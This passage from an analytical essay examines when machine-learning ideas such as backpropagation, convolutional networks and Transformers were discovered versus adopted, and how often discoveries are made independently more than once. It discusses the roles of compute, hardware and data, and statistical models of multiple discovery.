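Neglected discoveries also test whether others would have found the same idea, and Niemitalo's blog post is a rare example from machine learning. Hardly anyone in the field read it, so it could not have stopped anyone from having the same idea. Two groups had it within four years, as Merton would have predicted. But a neglected discovery has little effect on history, as a contributor says of Mendel, so these tests provide the least evidence about the discoveries that mattered most. Methods that AI companies keep secret could provide better tests, but o1 shows that an announcement alone can reveal a lot.

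The wait before a discovery is easier to study than the gap before someone else finds it independently, because publication can end other groups' searches. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 2% chance a year of finding an idea. The first success takes about five and a half years on average. Without the group that succeeded, the other nine would need about six more years on average. When the odds stay constant, a long wait after the inputs are available therefore suggests that the idea would have come much later without its finder.

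In practice, the chance that someone will find an idea changes over time. Researchers overlooked rectified units for more than twenty years after backpropagation became popular, but without Glorot's group in 2011, the field would not have taken another twenty years to adopt them. By then far more people were training deep networks, and Nair and Hinton had already published on rectified units. The long delay is strong evidence that an idea can be feasible for years before anyone uses it, but it does very little to show that any one person was needed to find it.

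## When ideas were found and when they were adopted

In 1979, ten years after he used rectified linear units, Kunihiko Fukushima built a convolutional network, the design that later came to dominate image recognition. Most computer vision researchers switched to such networks between 2012 and 2014, once they had fast GPUs and more than a million labelled photographs, neither of which Fukushima had needed. The claim that ideas arrive when their inputs allow can therefore be true of when ideas are adopted even if it is false of when they are discovered.

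### Dates for five ideas

The table below gives discovery, demonstration and adoption dates, as defined earlier, for five ideas. A document counts as the discovery only if it presents the idea for its current purpose. Adoption means that most researchers on the relevant task were using the idea, and the adoption dates are judgements.

| Idea | Discovery | Demonstration | Adoption | Discovery to demonstration | Discovery to adoption |
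|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1974, Werbos's thesis | 1986, NETtalk and the *Nature* paper | late 1980s, for training neural networks | 12 years | about 14 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1979, Fukushima's network | 1989, postal digits | 2014, image recognition | 10 years | 35 years |
| LSTM | 1995, technical report | 2009, handwriting contests | about 2015, speech and translation | 14 years | about 20 years |
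| Attention | 2014, Bahdanau's paper | 2014, the same paper | about 2016, translation | none | about 2 years |
| Residual connections | May 2015, Highway Networks | December 2015, ResNet | about 2017, image recognition and Transformers | 7 months | about 2 years |

The LSTM dates are the least certain. Networks that Alex Graves helped to train won contests in reading connected handwriting in 2009, but someone could reasonably pick an earlier or later success instead.

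The lags would change considerably if different work counted as the discovery. The date for backpropagation would move back to 1960 if methods for steering rockets count, and forward to 1982 if Werbos's thesis contained too little about neural networks. If the LSTM memory cell was the first residual connection, the idea took about 22 years to be adopted instead of two.

In June 2026 Schmidhuber traced Transformers, residual learning and GANs to his group's work in Munich in 1990 and 1991, when, as he recalls, computing was millions of times more expensive. The newsletter writer akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts much of this history but objects that describing an idea in a technical report is different from making it work at scale. That seems right, and it is a reason to record both when an idea was found and when it was adopted, instead of arguing over which date is correct.

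Researchers adopted four of the five ideas between 2014 and about 2017, although the discoveries of those four span 36 years. One would expect this if adoption required inputs that all four shared, such as GPUs, but discovery did not.

The table contains only ideas that researchers have already adopted, so the short delays in the last two rows don't show that good ideas are now adopted quickly. An idea from 2014 that takes as long to be adopted as convolutional networks did won't qualify for the table until 2049.

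### One filter for the whole image

In an ordinary layer, every unit has a separate weight for every pixel. If the network learns to recognize a vertical edge in the top left corner, it has to learn the same thing again for every other part of the image. A convolutional layer instead has a small grid of weights, called a filter, and computes the same weighted sum at each position:

output(i, j) = f(sum over r and s of k(r, s) × x(i + r, j + s) + b)

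Here x is the image, k is the filter, and r and s run over the filter's rows and columns.

The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. Applied to the row of pixels 0 0 0 9 9 9 9, it gives 0 0 9 0 0 0, where the 9 marks the edge between dark and bright pixels. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0 0 0 9 0 0, so the same filter finds the edge wherever it is.

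Most convolutional networks also have pooling layers, which keep only a summary of each small neighbourhood. If the network keeps the larger number in each pair, both outputs above become 0 9 0. The result still shows an edge near the middle, but not its exact position. By stacking filters and pooling layers, the network can build up from edges to corners to whole digits or faces.

Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a layer needs. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. An ordinary layer with 576 units would need 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights, while the convolutional layer needs 25 for each filter, plus b. Backpropagation works as before, except that the program adds up the derivatives from all 576 positions before changing a shared weight.

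Fukushima invented his network, the neocognitron, at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and used it to recognize handwritten characters, according to History of Information's *The Neocognitron, Perhaps the Earliest Multilayered Artificial Neural Network*. It already alternated between layers that detected features and layers that tolerated small shifts. But it learned by its own rule, because almost nobody working on neural networks in 1979 knew about backpropagation.

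Once backpropagation became popular, several groups quickly combined it with shared filters. In October 1987, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues described a network that slides its filters along a recording instead of across an image, in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*. It learned to recognize phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, without needing their exact timing. Wei Zhang and colleagues in Japan trained a similar network on images of letters in 1988. In 1989, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues, reported an error rate of 1% on digits from US postal codes when the network could reject about 9% of them.

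A fourth group, Homma, Atlas and Marks, independently found the idea of using convolutions in a neural network, but did not train the network by backpropagation. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Spatio-Temporal Bipolar Patterns*, they replaced the multiplications in each unit with convolutions, also to classify phonemes. They trained the network with extended versions of two older rules, one of them Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer.

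The others were not all independent either. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote Waibel's paper, and LeCun had worked in Hinton's group in Toronto before he joined Bell Laboratories in late 1988. Even so, the combination fits the inputs view well. The layout was public, the training method became famous in 1986, and people combined them within about a year. Fukushima's step is harder to explain this way, because nothing in particular had become available in 1979.

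### From postal digits to AlexNet

By 1989, researchers had invented convolutional networks, trained them by backpropagation and shown that they worked on a useful task, but it took another 23 years to convince the field.

LeCun (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* that by the late 1990s, a neural network system his team had built was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank checks in the United States. Yet most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks by then, which LeCun blames on shortages of computing power, data and software. A typical Unix workstation could do about ten million arithmetic operations a second, so training a simple network to read characters could take weeks. Large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. Researchers also had to write their own software from scratch, and many institutions were reluctant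 to share code.

In the late 1980s, researchers could run small experiments, but nobody could train a network large enough for ordinary photographs. One of LeCun's 1989 networks had fewer than 10,000 weights and took three days to train on about 7,300 digits. In *Fast Back-Propagation Learning Methods for Neural Networks in Speech* (1988), Haffner, Waibel and colleagues used a parallel computer to train a network to distinguish the sounds b, d and g, and the training took less than a minute.

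GPUs gradually changed that. Other researchers ran convolutional networks on them in 2006 and 2009, but had to tailor their programs closely to the chips. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, presented a more flexible version that cut training from months to days. This let the researchers try many designs, and they set records on three standard image datasets. Later that year, a group of such networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives their error rate as 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for human test subjects. The best method without neural networks made about six times as many errors as the winner.

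LeCun says that computer vision researchers largely ignored the records that convolutional networks were setting on tasks such as finding pedestrians.

They could not ignore the 2012 ImageNet contest. The winning network, now known as AlexNet, came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for playing video games. The entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The group released its code, and LeCun recalls that almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks within two years.

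This result was delayed mostly by a lack of computing power and data. Training AlexNet took very roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which would have taken about 1,600 years on the workstations LeCun describes and about 16 years on a desktop computer from 2005. The ImageNet contest began only in 2010. Earlier image collections had tens of thousands of labelled pictures, too few for a network of that size. AlexNet appeared only about two years after both inputs were in place.

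But part of the wait was for ideas that needed no new hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with rectified linear units reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh units, and said they couldn't have experimented with such large networks otherwise. They also used dropout, a then recent method that switches off half the units at random during training so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout, rectified units and small shifts of the training images, along with a few other recent techniques, can remove about 60% of the errors made by a copy of LeCun's 1989 network. They would have raised its training time from three days to nearly twelve, which would have been slow but possible in 1989.

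LeCun also attributes the late arrival of backpropagation to hardware. He argues that multiplication was so slow before the 1980s that researchers preferred all-or-nothing neurons, which need only addition. Smooth neurons became practical when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations a second. This helps explain the preference, but not why nobody tried smooth neurons on a toy problem such as exclusive-or.

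### Old algorithms and new datasets

The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016) that the timing of breakthroughs depends mostly on when the data becomes available. He compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six well-known advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
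| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | under a year |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that many of the algorithms behind future breakthroughs might already be published, but that no one had yet assembled the right data for them.

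The comparison is striking, but its result depends heavily on the choice of cases. He took the "most publicized" advances of the previous thirty years, so the comparison includes no datasets that led nowhere and no algorithms that succeeded at once. All six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992, so their ages rise down the table largely because the advances get later.

He also dated each algorithm from the original method, calling the later system a "variant" of it, but dated each dataset from its latest version. GoogLeNet counts as a 25-year-old idea, even though it relied on techniques that had become common only a few years earlier. Watson's documents came partly from Wikipedia, which was ten years old in 2011, but he counted from a 2010 update. If he had dated the data by its origin and the algorithms by their newest essential part, the gap would have been much smaller and might have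 disappeared.

Some of the datasets had to be new. For example, nobody could report human-level play on a standard set of Atari games before someone had assembled the set. The comparison also leaves out computing power. Researchers generally use the best hardware they can get, so the chips would probably have looked as new as the data, and the comparison can't show whether data or hardware was delaying progress.

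The Transformer, published a year after the essay, doesn't fit the pattern. By the same method, its algorithm was attention, and both attention and the Transformer's translation data dated from 2014, three years earlier.

In 2016, Wissner-Gross thought existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standard examinations within a few years, given the right data. Language models can now do both, but they needed far more computing power than anyone was using then, and almost all of them use Transformers, which were introduced in 2017.

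### Cheap computation or lucky hardware

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why simple ideas are adopted late. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers plan as if available computing power were fixed. Under that assumption, the way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the problem, such as the principles of chess or the shape of the vocal tract. This helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, general methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones.

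Sutton's clearest example is chess. Researchers had known for decades how to search through possible moves, but many of them considered it crude. In 1997 a computer using massive search on special hardware beat the world champion. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, about twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. On this account, a general method can be well known but unfashionable for a long time because it is not yet the best use of the computers people have.

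Sutton's examples are all successes, and he leaves out general methods that failed despite plenty of computing power. Convolution also fits his argument awkwardly. He mentions it as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use, but it builds in human knowledge about images: that nearby pixels belong together and that an object can appear anywhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered these assumptions an advantage because they let a network work with fewer weights.

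For Sutton, the amount of computing power is what matters. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that the kind of hardware matters just as much. An idea wins the hardware lottery, in her terms, when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, which makes them a poor match for neural networks. GPUs were a much better match, but nobody had designed them for that purpose, so Hooker calls their arrival a fluke.

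In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with far fewer processors, using two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software can have the same effect. Until the 1990s, students of AI learned Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suit chains of logical rules and make neural networks tedious to write. Hooker thinks this partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

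LeCun trained a network with multiple layers on an ordinary processor in 1989, so Hooker overstates her case when she writes that this was not possible. Her argument does hold for networks the size of AlexNet. Some chips did suit neural networks. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Laboratories built one that ran trained convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations. Within two years, more flexible chips could match it, and the company never used it commercially. LeCun concluded that researchers need hardware that is cheap, easy to program and widely available, as GPUs later were.

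If Hooker is right, whether an idea is adopted depends partly on decisions made for unrelated reasons. Without a large market for video games, convolutional networks might have caught on considerably later, even with the same overall progress in electronics. She also worries that current hardware is holding back newer ideas. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional ones, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other chips built for machine learning. Designing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so few companies will do it for an unproven method. Capsule networks may simply be a worse idea, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

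### Methods that help more at larger scale

Even an idea that runs well on a small computer may show little benefit there. Researchers often measure a new method's gain by how much less computing power it needs to match an old one, so a method that needs a tenth as much has a gain of 10. By this measure, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods for training language models improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

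In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind that number. They swapped out the components of a small Transformer one at a time, including the activation function, the normalization and the rule for updating the weights. Most changes made less than a twofold difference in efficiency. The gains also overlapped. The individual gains, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, multiplied to 21.7, but a network with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

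The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Each network's error fell towards a minimum that no method can beat, and the remaining error followed a power law in the compute C:

LSTM: A × C⁻ᵃ

Transformer: B × C⁻ᵇ

If b is larger than a, the Transformer improves faster, and its gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a is 80% of b, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, without any improvement to the method.

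Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early type of Transformer gave a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data better when training those Transformers, as DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022, multiplied the gain by another 3.7, an improvement that also depends on scale. All the other innovations Gundlach and colleagues considered multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, they divide the credit by logarithms, which attributes 88% of it to the two changes that depend on scale.

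These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had 29 million weights, and they depend heavily on small differences in a and b. Researchers have also spent much less effort learning how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The group did no experiments on training data, which may explain some of the 6.5-fold difference between its total and Ho's. The general finding is more secure than the numbers, because the advantage grew within the tested range, from 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy to 29 at a higher one.

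Compute can therefore affect which ideas people recognize as good, even when thinking of those ideas takes little compute. Someone who compared the two designs on a very small computer would have seen a useful improvement, but no sign that it would transform the field. Rectified linear units had a similar problem on handwritten digits. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher without a big computer would have good reason to discard such a method.

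Measured rates of progress also depend on the baseline. The researchers consider a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their weights for each word. The methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, where the gain is always a factor of 2. Nobody invents anything during the series, so the apparent progress comes entirely from larger training runs.

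### Counting old ideas as new ones

A forecaster who dates ideas by their adoption can easily mistake a backlog for a burst of invention. Suppose researchers find two useful ideas a year, whatever computers they have, but can't use any of them until a faster chip arrives. When it arrives after twenty years, they have forty unused ideas. Over the next four years they adopt all forty, plus the eight they find in that time. Adoption jumps from zero to twelve ideas a year, and will fall to two once the backlog is gone. Researchers found ideas at the same rate throughout, but the forecaster sees the jump and concludes that faster chips produce new ideas.

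Researchers adopted convolutional networks, LSTM, attention and residual connections between 2014 and about 2017. The first two ideas were decades old, and the other two were new. Crediting the computing power of the 2010s with all four discoveries would double the number it appears to have produced. It does deserve some credit for the new ones, because GPUs drew people into the field, and some of those people discovered attention and residual connections.

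Looking only at discovery dates can lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that compute hardly matters, because Fukushima and Hochreiter worked with very little of it. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) came closer to the truth about performance in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They set a record with old-fashioned backpropagation and a graphics card, and suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their claim is about what makes known methods work, and it can be correct even if better hardware never leads anyone to a new idea.

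A large backlog of good but unadopted ideas could sustain rapid adoption for years with no new discoveries. Nobody has a reliable way to count these ideas, because a good idea can look exactly like a bad one until the right hardware exists.

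## How often discoveries are made more than once

Estimates of how often more than one person independently makes the same discovery range from about 0.02% of US patents to 55% of major inventions. The largest handmade list of these multiples contains 1,434, according to Li and colleagues, nearly ten times as many as Ogburn and Thomas listed. But a list of multiples doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. The more useful studies start with a whole population of projects, papers or patents and look for multiples within it.

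### Scooped scientists and protein structures

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. By Clancy's account, 63% said this had happened at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the typical respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. That is consistent with the 63%, because a scientist who completes forty projects with a 2.5% risk on each has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

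Hagstrom had to rely on scientists' own judgment of whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, had better records from structural biology, in the Protein Data Bank. Biologists must deposit a protein's three-dimensional structure there before a journal will publish it. The structure stays hidden until roughly the date of publication, usually two to six months after deposit. A second team that deposits the same structure during those months can't have copied it from the database, so the two teams very probably worked separately.

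Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Each race had at least two teams but produced only one new structure, so more than one team found about 2.5% of the separate results. Clancy cites an earlier draft that put the figure at 2.9% of proteins. Both figures leave out teams that gave up before depositing anything and teams that would have found the structure a year later.

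The economists also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average estimate was 27%, but the rate in the records was about 3%. This roughly ninefold overestimate is a reason to doubt, at least in this field, Merton's view that scientists' anxiety about priority was a sign that somebody else was usually close behind.

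### New words, paired citations and patents

Other researchers have looked for signs of multiples in published text. Clancy describes a study in which Painter and colleagues tracked new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. Between 2007 and 2011, 3,488 new terms appeared that were used again in a later year, and 197 of them (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more plausible, because one author can publish two papers containing the same new term.

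Michaël Bikard, of the business school INSEAD, looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, as if they shared credit. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Clancy puts PubMed at 29.3 million papers, so there are fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers. But Bikard's method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers that cite them together are available in full. It also relies on how scientists give credit, as he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, so it misses a second discoverer whom nobody credits.

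The lowest figure, 0.02%, comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed essentially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, and Clancy gets the 0.02% by comparing these with about 6.3 million successful applications. An interference required both inventors to apply, so this count omits anyone who learned of a rival and dropped the project.

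### Potter's major inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* counts only important inventions. He selected about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, and searched the history of each for other people with the same idea. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them. For 72, at least two efforts succeeded or came close.

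The larger number includes people who only described an invention or who tried seriously to build it and failed. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, although he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later used successfully. Potter counted such efforts only if the basic mechanism could plausibly have worked. He left out clear copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, which Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. If historians described two efforts as independent, he generally accepted that without much further checking.

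| Count | Population | What counts as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | academics' current projects, 1966 | someone else got there first | about 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | protein structures, 1999–2017 | two teams finished within months | 5% of projects |
| Painter and colleagues | terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | two papers introduced a term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
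| Bikard | biomedical papers | later authors cite two papers side by side | under 0.04 pairs per 100 papers |
| Ganguli and colleagues | US patents, 1998–2014 | a formal dispute over who was first | 0.02% of patents |
| Potter, successes | major inventions, 1800–1970 | two efforts worked or nearly did | 38% of inventions |
| Potter, all efforts | major inventions, 1800–1970 | any plausible description or attempt | 55% of inventions |

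### Why the figures differ

The researchers allowed very different amounts of time for a second discoverer to appear. Hill and Stein counted a second team only if it finished within months of the first, whereas Lilienfeld's patent came 22 years before Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor. A 3% chance each year compounds to 46% over twenty years, so rates of 3% in one study and 55% in another could come from ideas with fairly similar yearly chances of being rediscovered.

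The rate also depends on what counts as a multiple. Excluding mere descriptions and failed attempts lowers Potter's figure from 55% to 38%. Whether to exclude them depends on the question. Lilienfeld's patent is good evidence that someone else would have thought of a transistor, but not that anyone could have made one in 1926. Estimates from patent records also vary widely with what is measured. According to Clancy, about 14% of a large sample of US patents later served as grounds for rejecting somebody else's application as not new. After removing partial overlaps, he estimates that inventors reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions within a decade. That upper bound is 400 times the interference rate, although some of the later applicants may have copied the earlier patents.

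Importance probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts available before anyone started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Clancy reports that proteins with higher predictions drew many more teams. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams also finished the more promising structures faster. Ordinary citation counts can't show whether an idea drew several finders because it was important or became well known because several people announced it. Using predictions avoids this problem.

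### The chance of no second finder in twenty years

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if the first finder dropped an idea. If somebody else has a probability p of finding it in any given year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is

(1 − p)²⁰

If the chance that someone finds an idea is 2% a year, there is a 67% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. At 3% a year, that falls to 54%. If the 2% to 3% risk covers a two-year project instead, the yearly chance is about half as large, and the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%. But if many people are looking for an important idea and the yearly chance is 10%, there is only a 12% chance that nobody finds it in that time.

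The 10% figure is illustrative, but Clancy's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. When people can recognize in advance that an idea is important, many look for it, and if one finder missed it, another would probably find it, but most other ideas lack this backup. He is most concerned about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them and losing one finder could cause a very long delay. Rectified linear units may have been an idea of this kind in the 1990s.

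Potter's results cast some doubt on this concern. His list includes inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as those based on electrical induction, and multiples were still very common. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't separate these inventions from those whose importance people had recognized in advance.

Clancy also points out that the yearly chance may rise as researchers learn more about neighbouring problems, or fall as they lose interest in the area. Publication usually prevents anyone from checking, because potential second finders hear about the first discovery, but wars and political divisions sometimes keep the news from them. After the First World War began, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%, and the titles of papers on the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold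 War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

These cases show that separated communities don't simply reproduce each other's work. They are weaker evidence about any particular idea, because the two sides were often asking different questions. However, Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics after the Cold War had no obvious large effect on the quality of American work, perhaps because both sides already had the main ideas.

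### Two large studies of citation records

Two recent studies search for multiples across much larger collections of papers. Li and colleagues, who concluded that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, began with more than 40 million journal articles and used a disruption score:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

An article's score is (i − j)/(i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If these are 70, 20 and 110, the score is 0.25. A high score suggests that people now cite the article instead of the work it built on. The researchers selected 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries. One example they give is a pair of 1953 papers on the structure of DNA,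 by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, which both rejected an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey.

This rule can group papers that replaced the same older work with different ideas. It also doesn't test independence, and Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data. Li and colleagues report how group sizes vary, but not what share of the 12,564 articles were grouped with another, so their study does little to show that most breakthroughs are multiples.

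The disruption score can also miss real multiples. When one co-discoverer cites another, every later paper that cites both adds to j and lowers the score. One example, discussed in Kim, Kojaku and Ahn's *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, is the mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published it in 1964, weeks before Peter Higgs published his version. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15 and Higgs's −0.27, so neither would pass Li and colleagues' threshold, even though the discovery won a Nobel Prize.

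Kim and colleagues instead use a program that takes random walks through the citation network and learns two vectors for each paper, one for the work it drew on and one for the work it influenced. If two papers have nearly the same second vector, they may report the same discovery. The group found 18,417 such pairs, examined 80 highly cited ones by hand and judged 64 of them genuine.

Their standard for a simultaneous discovery seems generous. One example pairs a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham with a 1964 paper that Kohn also co-wrote. Another pairs Steven Weinberg's 1967 model of leptons with work Sheldon Glashow published six years earlier.

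The 18,417 pairs are also difficult to turn into a rate, because accounts differ on which papers were searched. In its summary, the group attributes the pairs to the Web of Science database, from which it used 54.9 million papers. That would be about three pairs per 10,000 papers. But *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* describes the same search as covering physics. If the pairs came only from the 644,000 American Physical Society papers the group also studied, the rate would be nearly three per 100.

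### Counting multiples in machine learning

In *Catalyst Papers*, Fan Huang applied Kim and colleagues' method to 36,113 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The first search returned 483,809 pairs from the same year, most of them unrelated papers with very few citations. Huang then required different authors, at least three citations for each paper and a clear topic, which left 162 pairs. Only four of these pairs matched papers on the same topic.

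Huang confirmed a pair only if neither paper cited the other and later papers often cited both. Among the 80 most similar pairs, only one pair on the same topic met both conditions. One paper is about the measurements a robot needs for fitting tasks, and the other is a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands. The two are in the same field but hardly look like the same discovery.

The test would also reject some of the clearest multiples at ICLR, such as Concrete and Gumbel-Softmax or the three flow matching papers, because these papers acknowledge one another. Huang therefore has weak evidence that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. Huang's explanation for the difference is more plausible: researchers post papers on arXiv so early that a possible second discovery often becomes a follow-up that cites the first.

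Li and colleagues' study is even less useful for machine learning, because it leaves out conference papers, where the field publishes most of its work. It gives the Transformer paper a disruption score of 0.03, far below the threshold for a breakthrough.

Second finders can also disappear during peer review. About 71% of ICLR's rejected submissions never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue, and nobody knows how many of those repeated an idea that someone else had just published. Hill and Stein mention that some journals now have a grace period during which they will still consider a scooped paper. Machine learning conferences generally excuse authors from comparing their work with papers that appeared in the few months before the deadline. Such rules help second finders publish, but they don't establish independence because they depend only on dates, and a few months can be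 long enough to read a paper and write up a variation on it.

There doesn't seem to be a survey like Hagstrom's for machine learning. The closest recent evidence comes from mathematics. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent describes a moderate result that another group published first with the help of AI, and another has seen collaborators lose papers to concurrent AI work. Some respondents now share less of their unfinished research. These anecdotes can't establish how often duplication happens. But if AI makes it much easier to attempt known problems while people hide what they are working on, duplicated discoveries should become more common than they were in Hagstrom's time.

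### How people choose the famous cases

Backpropagation, attention and the variational autoencoder are well-known examples of multiple discovery partly because the ideas themselves are famous. More researchers usually pursue important ideas, so these cases would greatly overstate how often the idea in an ordinary machine learning paper is discovered more than once. This bias matters less to forecasters, who care more about predicting advances as important as the Transformer than small improvements to it.

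Two other kinds of selection inflate the count even among important ideas. People who write about multiple discovery choose examples of it. People also search harder for precursors of methods that became famous than of methods that failed. Hardly anyone would care about Olli Niemitalo's 2010 blog post if GANs had failed. Some of the most determined searchers, such as Schmidhuber, are also claiming credit for themselves, which gives them a reason to treat similar ideas as the same.

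The count leaves out second finders who gave up or never published, which biases it downward. This makes it hard to say whether the famous cases exaggerate how often somebody else was close to an important idea.

A fairer count would choose the ideas before looking into their histories, as Potter did with inventions. It could start with the 27 papers that won ICLR's outstanding paper awards between 2021 and 2025. The conference chose them soon after they were written, so the list doesn't depend on which ideas later became famous. Someone could then look for other people who independently found each paper's idea, including in the rejected submissions, which ICLR keeps public.

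## What simultaneous discovery implies about inevitability

Even a perfect count of multiples would not prove that discoveries are inevitable, because multiples can also occur by chance. The time between two independent discoveries is better evidence of whether an idea needed its first finder, but it is easy to misread. Most long gaps go unobserved because people learn of a published idea before they can discover it independently, and short gaps can result from a common cause.

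### Picking apples blindfolded

In *Little Science, Big Science*, Derek de Solla Price (1963) compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples, each grabbing one at random. Each man has a 1 in 1,000 chance of grabbing a particular apple, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Other apples end up with two or three hands on them, although no apple was easier to find than the rest.

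When many people each have a small chance of success, the number of finders follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If an idea has m finders on average in some period, the chance that exactly k people find it is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. The table works this out for three averages.

| Average finders per idea | No finder | One finder | Several finders | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
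|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

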